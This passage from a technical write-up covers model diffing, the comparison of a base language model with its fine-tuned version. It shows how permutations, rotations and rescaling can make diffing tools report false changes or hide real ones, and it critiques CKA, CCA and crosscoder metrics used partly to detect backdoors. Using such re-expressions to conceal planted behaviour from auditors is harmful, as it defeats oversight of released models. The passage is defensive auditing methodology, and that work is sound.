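1. Establish the lineage. If the documentation doesn't name the base model, run the hidden-unit test by Zhu and colleagues. It fails if someone shuffled the units after fine-tuning, but they also provide a test that aligns the units first. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) offers another check for disguised copies. It multiplies the weight matrices of a block, ignoring the nonlinear function between them, and builds a signature around the trace of the result. Reordering the hidden units leaves this trace unchanged, and so does rotating the stream.

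2. Test whether the units are still in their slots. Load both models with the same code, then check whether each unit and stream coordinate resembles its same-numbered counterpart more than any other. For activations, use tens of thousands of tokens from several kinds of text. If nearly all the coordinates stay in place and the exceptions vary with the text, keep the original order.

3. Align only if that test fails. Search only the symmetries that the architecture allows, including sign flips where they apply, and check the result on text that played no part in the fit. If only a few percent of the coordinates match consistently, a coordinate-level diff has no sound basis.

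4. Compare invariants. Inherited slots don't rule out rescaling or changes of basis inside heads. Wang multiplied normalization gains by random factors between 0.5 and 2 and adjusted the next matrices to compensate. The function stayed the same, but the distance between base and instruct attention weights grew to between 7 and 23 times its original value. So fold the gains, then compare the OV products of heads, their query-key products (plane by plane with RoPE), and the products of value and outgoing weights in SwiGLU units together with the gate weights. For adapters, compare the full weight change.

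5. Run the whole procedure on the base model and a re-expressed copy of it. To make the copy, reorder its hidden units and heads, change the value-output bases, rescale the value branches and apply a signed permutation to an RMSNorm stream. Check that the logits agree up to rounding. Every difference the procedure then reports, beyond rounding error, is false.

Aligning a model with an exact copy of itself is easy, since recovering a relabelling takes far less text than matching two models that differ. A harder test is to re-express the fine-tuned model as well and compare that copy with the base. This comparison should show the same changes as the one with the original fine-tune. If it shows more, the alignment has probably introduced errors. If it shows fewer, the alignment may have hidden changes that fine-tuning made.

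## Comparing activations and learned features

Coordinates matter just as much for comparing two models' activations as for comparing their weights. Several diffing tools run both models on the same text and subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at each token. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on these differences, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses them to study models fine-tuned on narrow data.

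### When subtraction fails

Suppose someone rotates a model's residual stream by an orthogonal matrix U and adjusts the weights so that the function stays the same. Where the original has the activation h, the copy has Uh, and

|Uh − h|² = 2|h|² − 2h · Uh.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random rotation makes Uh nearly perpendicular to h. The last term is then close to zero, and the difference is about √2 times as long as h. Subtracting the activations therefore makes the copy look unrelated to the original, even though their outputs are identical.

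*Polymorphism Is Rotation* fitted rotations between versions of Pythia-70m. These rotations move a typical vector by 1.41 times its length between independent runs, and by 0.74 times its length between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a single run. A sparse autoencoder with an explained variance of 0.91 at one of these checkpoints scored −0.86 at the other, worse than always predicting the mean. Applying a single fitted rotation raised the score to 0.73.

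A rotation also hides real changes. Suppose fine-tuning adds a vector δ with 5% of h's length, and a rotation U is then applied to the fine-tuned model. Subtracting the original activation from the new one gives (U − I)h + Uδ, and Uδ makes up only about 0.1% of the squared length. Averaging over many texts doesn't help, because (U − I)h averages to (U − I) times the mean activation, which is rarely zero. Undoing the rotation before subtracting leaves exactly δ.

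Ordinary fine-tuning mostly preserves the base model's coordinates, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's is a reasonable default. A quick check is to run the base model's sparse autoencoder on the fine-tuned model's activations. If it explains much less of their variance than it does for the base model, the two models probably don't share a basis.

### What a comparison should ignore

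Yao and colleagues' rule is that anything that changes under a function-preserving change of the weights describes the parameterization, not the function. The rule excludes different properties of the activations depending on where in the model they are read, because the residual stream, attention keys and ReLU layers each allow different function-preserving changes.

Yao and colleagues classify common quantities by the largest family of transformations that leaves them unchanged. Three of these quantities compare two models on a shared set of inputs. Procrustes distance measures the difference that remains between the two sets of activations after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the combinations of each model's coordinates that correlate most strongly across the two models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the models'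 matrices of inner products between the activations for each pair of inputs. The table applies this classification to comparisons between two models when only one of them is transformed.

| Quantity | Rotating one model | Rescaling one model uniformly | Any invertible change to one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between a vector from each model | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Cosine between two vectors in one model | Same | Same | Changes |
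| Norm of an activation | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Procrustes distance | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Linear CKA | Same | Same | Changes |
| CCA | Same | Same | Same |

Rotating a model's activations doesn't change the cosine between two vectors in that model, because both vectors rotate together. But the cosine between a base model's refusal direction and a fine-tuned model's can fall from 1 to nearly 0 if someone rotates the released fine-tuned model. Dividing all activations by their average norm removes the effect of rescaling them by a common factor. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is suitable for comparing residual streams but not ReLU layers. It is also unsuitable for the vectors just after a normalization layer, because folding the gains into the next layer's weights rescales each coordinate of those vectors by a different factor.

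An analysis with several steps can lack an invariance that one of its steps has. For example, CCA is invariant to all invertible linear transformations of the activations, but SVCCA is not. SVCCA keeps only the largest principal components before applying CCA, and which components are largest depends on the scale of each direction.

It matters where in the network activations are read. At the keys, for example, cosine similarity can change while every attention score stays the same. Take a head with two RoPE planes and the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0), where the first two coordinates span one plane. Their cosine is 0. Tripling the components of every key in that plane and dividing those of every query by three leaves the attention scores unchanged, but the keys become (3, 0, 1, 0) and (3, 0, −1, 0), whose cosine is 0.8. Without RoPE, even more changes to the keys leave the scores unchanged,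 and no inner product between keys is preserved by all of them. Doubling every key and halving every query is one such change, and it multiplies every inner product by four. An inner product preserved by this change would have to be zero everywhere, which is impossible.

This has practical consequences for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory during text generation by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that it works, but they point out that two copies of a model with the same function can discard different tokens. They suggest asking how much the attention scores would change if one key replaced the other:

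d(k₁, k₂)² = the average of (q · (k₁ − k₂))² over the queries q.

In the example, the keys differ by (0, 0, 2, 0) both before and after the change, and the queries in the second plane are unchanged, so d is also unchanged.

Yao and colleagues argue that the geometry of a trained model's weights is a fact only about those weights and the procedure that produced them, and that anyone who claims more has to show that the same geometry appears across seeds and training runs. This seems right, even though training produces one particular set of weights and people deploy and study that set. There is still reason to study the stored weights, since someone who plans to round a model to 4 bits has good reason to care about its largest coordinates. But a change in those coordinates is not evidence that fine-tuning taught the model something.

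### Measures that ignore too much

It might seem safest to use a measure that ignores as much as possible, such as CCA. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that this can make the comparison meaningless. Let X and Y hold two models' activations, with one row per input, and suppose that the models have at least as many coordinates as there are inputs. If no input's activation is a linear combination of the others', some invertible matrix A gives XA = Y. A measure s that ignores invertible matrices must then satisfy

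s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

Setting Z = X shows that the two models score the same as the first model compared with itself. For example, with one activation vector per prompt, 500 prompts and a stream of width 4,096, any such measure gives almost any two models a perfect score. Using more inputs avoids this problem, but Kornblith and colleagues also object that networks trained from different starting points develop similar large principal components, so the scale of a direction carries information. A measure that ignores scale can't be used to distinguish networks that match in their large components from networks that match only in their small ones.

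They recommend CKA, which keeps this information. For activations with the mean removed, linear CKA is

|YᵀX|² / (|XᵀX| · |YᵀY|).

CKA can also miss changes, because large components dominate it. Suppose a stream has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1, and fine-tuning replaces the smaller one with an unrelated signal of the same variance. CKA is still 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999, although half of the coordinates now carry different information. With enough inputs, the mean squared correlation from CCA would be 0.5. The signal for a rare trigger would probably be among the small components.

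In real fine-tunes, the apparent size of the change also depends on the measure. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that the cosine between raw activations before and after fine-tuning stayed above 0.96 on all four tasks. When the same activations were passed through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, the cosine between the feature strengths fell as low as 0.557. Neither figure is enough to determine how much the model changed. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 still differ by 28% of their length, so a high raw cosine doesn't mean the activations barely changed. The sparse features can switch on or off when an activation moves only slightly across a threshold, so a low cosine between feature strengths doesn't necessarily mean the activations changed much.

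CKA also doesn't measure whether the rest of the network can use a representation. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) gives the example of shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way. The shuffle is an orthogonal transformation, so it leaves CKA unchanged, but it destroys the image's spatial structure. The proposed alternative, stitching, connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer and measures how well the combined network performs. The form of the connecting layer determines which differences the test ignores. A layer that only mixes the channels at each pixel can undo a change of basis in the channels but can't unshuffle the pixels. For two transformers, one could restrict the connecting layer to a rotation.

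### Crosscoders and a rotated copy

A crosscoder avoids subtracting activations altogether. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it as a sparse dictionary for several sets of activations, and for diffing one trains it on both models at once. For each input x, an encoder computes one set of feature strengths f_j(x), most of them zero. Two decoders then reconstruct both activations from these strengths:

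h^base ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) d_j^base + b^base

h^ft ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) d_j^ft + b^ft

Each feature therefore has one direction in the base model and another in the fine-tuned model.

Suppose the second model differs from the first only by a rotation U, so that its activation is Uh where the first model's is h. If a dictionary reconstructs h, the same dictionary with all its vectors rotated by U reconstructs Uh with the same feature strengths and the same error. The encoder can compute those strengths from Uh by replacing each of its vectors w with Uw, because the dot product of Uw and Uh equals that of w and h. The crosscoder can therefore fit this pair as well as it fits two identical models, with d_j^ft = U d_j^base for every feature j.

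Whether the result looks like a change depends on how one compares the two directions. A common choice is the relative norm,

½ · (1 + (|d^ft| − |d^base|) / max(|d^ft|, |d^base|)),

which is 0 for a feature with no direction in the fine-tuned model, 1 for one with no direction in the base, and 0.5 when both norms are equal. U preserves lengths, so every feature scores 0.5, and the crosscoder correctly reports that the models share all their features. The cosine between d and Ud, however, is close to 0 for a random rotation. Someone who looked at the cosines would conclude that fine-tuning had redirected every feature in the model.

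For real base and fine-tuned models, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that the cosines of shared features peak at about 1, with a broad spread below that. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* also found close alignment for the vast majority of shared features and very low or negative cosines for a few. A peak near 1 is good evidence that the two models share a basis. If the peak were near 0 while the relative norms stayed near 0.5, one should fit a single rotation to the paired directions and recompute the cosines. Any remaining misalignment would reflect changes in individual features relative to the others.

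A high cosine can also be misleading. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* compared dictionaries trained separately on different Pythia-70m runs and found that the best matches between their directions had an average cosine above 0.9. Yet a dictionary from one run failed on the activations of another until a rotation corrected for the change of basis. The best matches among about 4,000 random directions in 512 dimensions would have cosines of only about 0.2. One possible explanation for the much higher cosines is that the dictionaries started from the same random weights and changed little during training. Testing whether a dictionary reconstructs the other model's activations is safer than relying on cosines.

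Some crosscoders cannot absorb a rotation so easily. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) looked for small changes from narrow fine-tuning. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss these because the usual loss favours features that help to reconstruct both models (*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, 2026). Kassem and colleagues therefore reserved 80% of the dictionary for non-shared features and trained these to predict the difference between the two models' activations. If one model were a randomly rotated copy of the other, that difference would be 1.41 times as long as the activations, and the reserved features would have to use their capacity to describe the rotation.

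### Features that only seem new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the usual training loss can give a feature a zero-length direction in the base model even when both models contain the concept. A zero-length base direction is therefore not enough to conclude that fine-tuning created the feature. To keep features sparse, the loss includes an L1 penalty, which for feature j is λf_j(|d_j^base| + |d_j^chat|), where λ is a constant, f_j is the feature's activation, and d_j^base and d_j^chat are its directions in the two models.

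Suppose a feature has strength 1 when it is active, and its true direction has length 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. For each model, the crosscoder learns the length m that minimizes (true length − m)² + λm, which is the true length minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, the learned length is 0.7 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The relative norm is then 1, while the true lengths would give 0.85. Minder and colleagues label features with a relative norm of 0.9 or more as chat-only, so the penalty λm alone has moved this feature into that group. They call this problem complete shrinkage.

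The penalty also permits latent decoupling, in which a crosscoder splits a shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active on the same inputs. The crosscoder can also represent the concept with one feature that has a direction in both models. The total penalty is f|d^base| + f|d^chat| in both cases, so the loss does not favor the single feature, even though it correctly shows that the models share the concept.

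Minder and colleagues trained such a crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and it produced 3,176 chat-only features. They then measured how much of each feature's chat direction they could find in the base model's activations, relative to the chat model's. They did this separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction error, where finding the direction means that shrinkage made the feature look chat-only, and for its reconstruction, where it means that other features already represent the concept. Many of the chat-only features scored as high on the reconstruction measure as ordinary shared features did, and some reached about 0.5 on the error measure.

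They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch. Splitting a concept into two features now uses up two of that fixed number, and nothing pushes short directions to zero. The chat-only features from this crosscoder showed almost no sign of either problem.

The test itself relies on a shared basis, because it searches the base model's activations for a direction taken from the chat model. It would find a feature that has turned by 60 degrees at only about half strength. It would find almost nothing in a randomly rotated copy, so it would wrongly confirm that any shared feature the crosscoder had split was new.

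Relative norms also depend on the overall scale of the activations. If someone multiplied a copy's residual stream by 5, every feature would score 0.9 and count as chat-only. Minder and colleagues noticed a milder shift of this kind in Gemma, whose chat version has larger activations, and interpreted it as the chat model amplifying shared representations. Any part of the increase that scales the whole stream equally may not change what the model computes, so it is better to normalize both models' activations before training the crosscoder.

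### Testing on models that do not differ

A direct way to look for false features is to diff a model with itself. Kassem and colleagues trained their crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their relative norm divides one direction's length by the sum of both lengths, so equal lengths again give 0.5. The non-shared features all had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, and steering the model with any of them had no meaningful effect. Their method therefore doesn't produce false features when the two sets of activations are identical.

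Both copies had the same weights in the same order, so the test can't show what happens when the coordinates differ. A stricter version would rotate or relabel one copy's coordinates first. The relative norms might well stay near 0.5, but the cosines and the loss on activation differences would change.

When comparing methods, Kassem and colleagues count a false positive when a method finds no feature with a confirmed causal effect in a fine-tuned model, which most people would call a miss. By this definition, the false positive rate over ten fine-tuned models was 0% for Delta-Crosscoder, 40% for an earlier method with designated shared features, and 60% for each of two BatchTopK crosscoders. These rates are evidence that Delta-Crosscoder finds more of the planted behaviours than the other methods.

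The researchers say little about how many of the reported features are spurious. They examined the three top-ranked features for each model and write that in most cases only the first was responsible for the behaviour, while the others had no systematic effect. By the usual definition, the others would be false positives, so the false positive rate would be well above zero.

### When a few features turn

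In the hardest case, fine-tuning rotates only some features instead of the whole stream, and dictionary-based tools can mistake the rotated features for new ones. Barez and colleagues warn that these false positives may persist even with BatchTopK, and recommend treating every feature that appears exclusive to one model as a hypothesis that needs further testing.

Following a feature as it rotates during training is easier if the checkpoints were saved. Barez and colleagues describe a method that trains a dictionary for each checkpoint, starting from the previous checkpoint's dictionary, so that features stay matched. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) instead trains crosscoders on snapshots from pretraining. Both approaches can show that two directions belong to the same feature, but not whether the feature's rotation changes what the model computes.

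When fine-tuning rotates a feature's direction, the effect on the network's function depends on whether the weights that use the feature rotate too. Suppose a feature has the direction (1, 0), and two hidden units read the residual stream with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2), so they receive 2 and 0. Fine-tuning then rotates the feature by 30 degrees, to about (0.87, 0.5). If the units' weights stay the same, they now receive 1.73 and 1, so the feature affects the second unit's input, which it didn't before. If both units' weights also rotate by 30 degrees, they receive 2 and 0 again. The rotation leaves the network's function unchanged only in this second case, and only if every other matrix that reads from or writes to this plane of the stream has rotated too.

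Other features make this harder to satisfy, because models store more features than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap. If a neighbouring feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), its cosine with the first is 0.6 before the turn and 0.92 after it. Rotations preserve the angles between vectors, so no rotation of the stream can turn the first feature this way and leave its neighbour in place. One can check for this by tabulating the cosines between feature directions within each model. If the tables differ by more than they do between repeated crosscoder runs, the change is not a pure rotation.

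In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters using six preference-training methods and compared each result with its base model. Using crosscoders, they found that many shared features had rotated after DPO, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In two of the models, a linear probe also became worse at distinguishing preferred answers from rejected ones, which they attribute to the rotation.

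A rotation of the whole stream can't be the reason, because a newly trained probe could rotate with it. The explanation works only if some features rotated relative to others. The training set-up partly supports this reading. The low-rank adapters changed only the query, key, value and output matrices of attention, so every MLP still reads the stream with its old weights, and any MLP that uses a rotated feature now receives a different input. But the study includes no ablations or other causal tests, and the angle between two decoders can also reflect an imperfect fit, so how much the rotation matters for behaviour remains unclear.

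The size of a weight change limits how many features can have rotated without changing the function the model computes. In a residual stream of width 3,584, like that of Qwen2.5-7B, rotating one typical plane by 30 degrees changes a matrix that reads from the stream by about 1.2% of its norm. Wang measured a distance of about 1.5% between the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and its instruct version. If that figure holds for each of these matrices, the weights can have compensated for only one or two rotations of this size. If a crosscoder showed hundreds of features rotated by 30 degrees in this model, those rotations would be either real changes in what the model computes or errors in the crosscoder.

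After folding the gains in both models, one can check a single feature by multiplying each later reading matrix, including the unembedding, by the feature's direction in the same model. This gives W^base d^base and W^ft d^ft for each matrix. For hidden units in their original slots, the two vectors should agree if the rotation is empty. Queries and keys have bases that can also change, so they need to be compared using the products described earlier, plane by plane with RoPE. If only some of the reading matrices agree, the parts of the model that use the others now receive a different signal.

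Another option is to find the rotation that takes the feature's new direction back to the old one, apply it to the whole fine-tuned model, and measure the distance to the base model's weights again. The rotation doesn't change what the fine-tuned model computes. The distance falls if the weights that read the feature had turned with it, but if they had stayed in place, the rotation moves them away from their counterparts in the base model. In the example, the first unit's weights would go from an exact match to a distance of about 1.04.

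Steering can then test how the feature affects outputs, by adding each model's own direction for the feature at the same strength and comparing the changes in the logits. As a control, adding the base model's direction to the fine-tuned model should have a different effect if the weights that read the feature have rotated too. Matching effects are evidence that the rotation left the function unchanged, but only on the prompts tested. A mismatch is ambiguous because fine-tuning may have changed something later in the model, so locating the cause still requires comparing the weights that read the feature.
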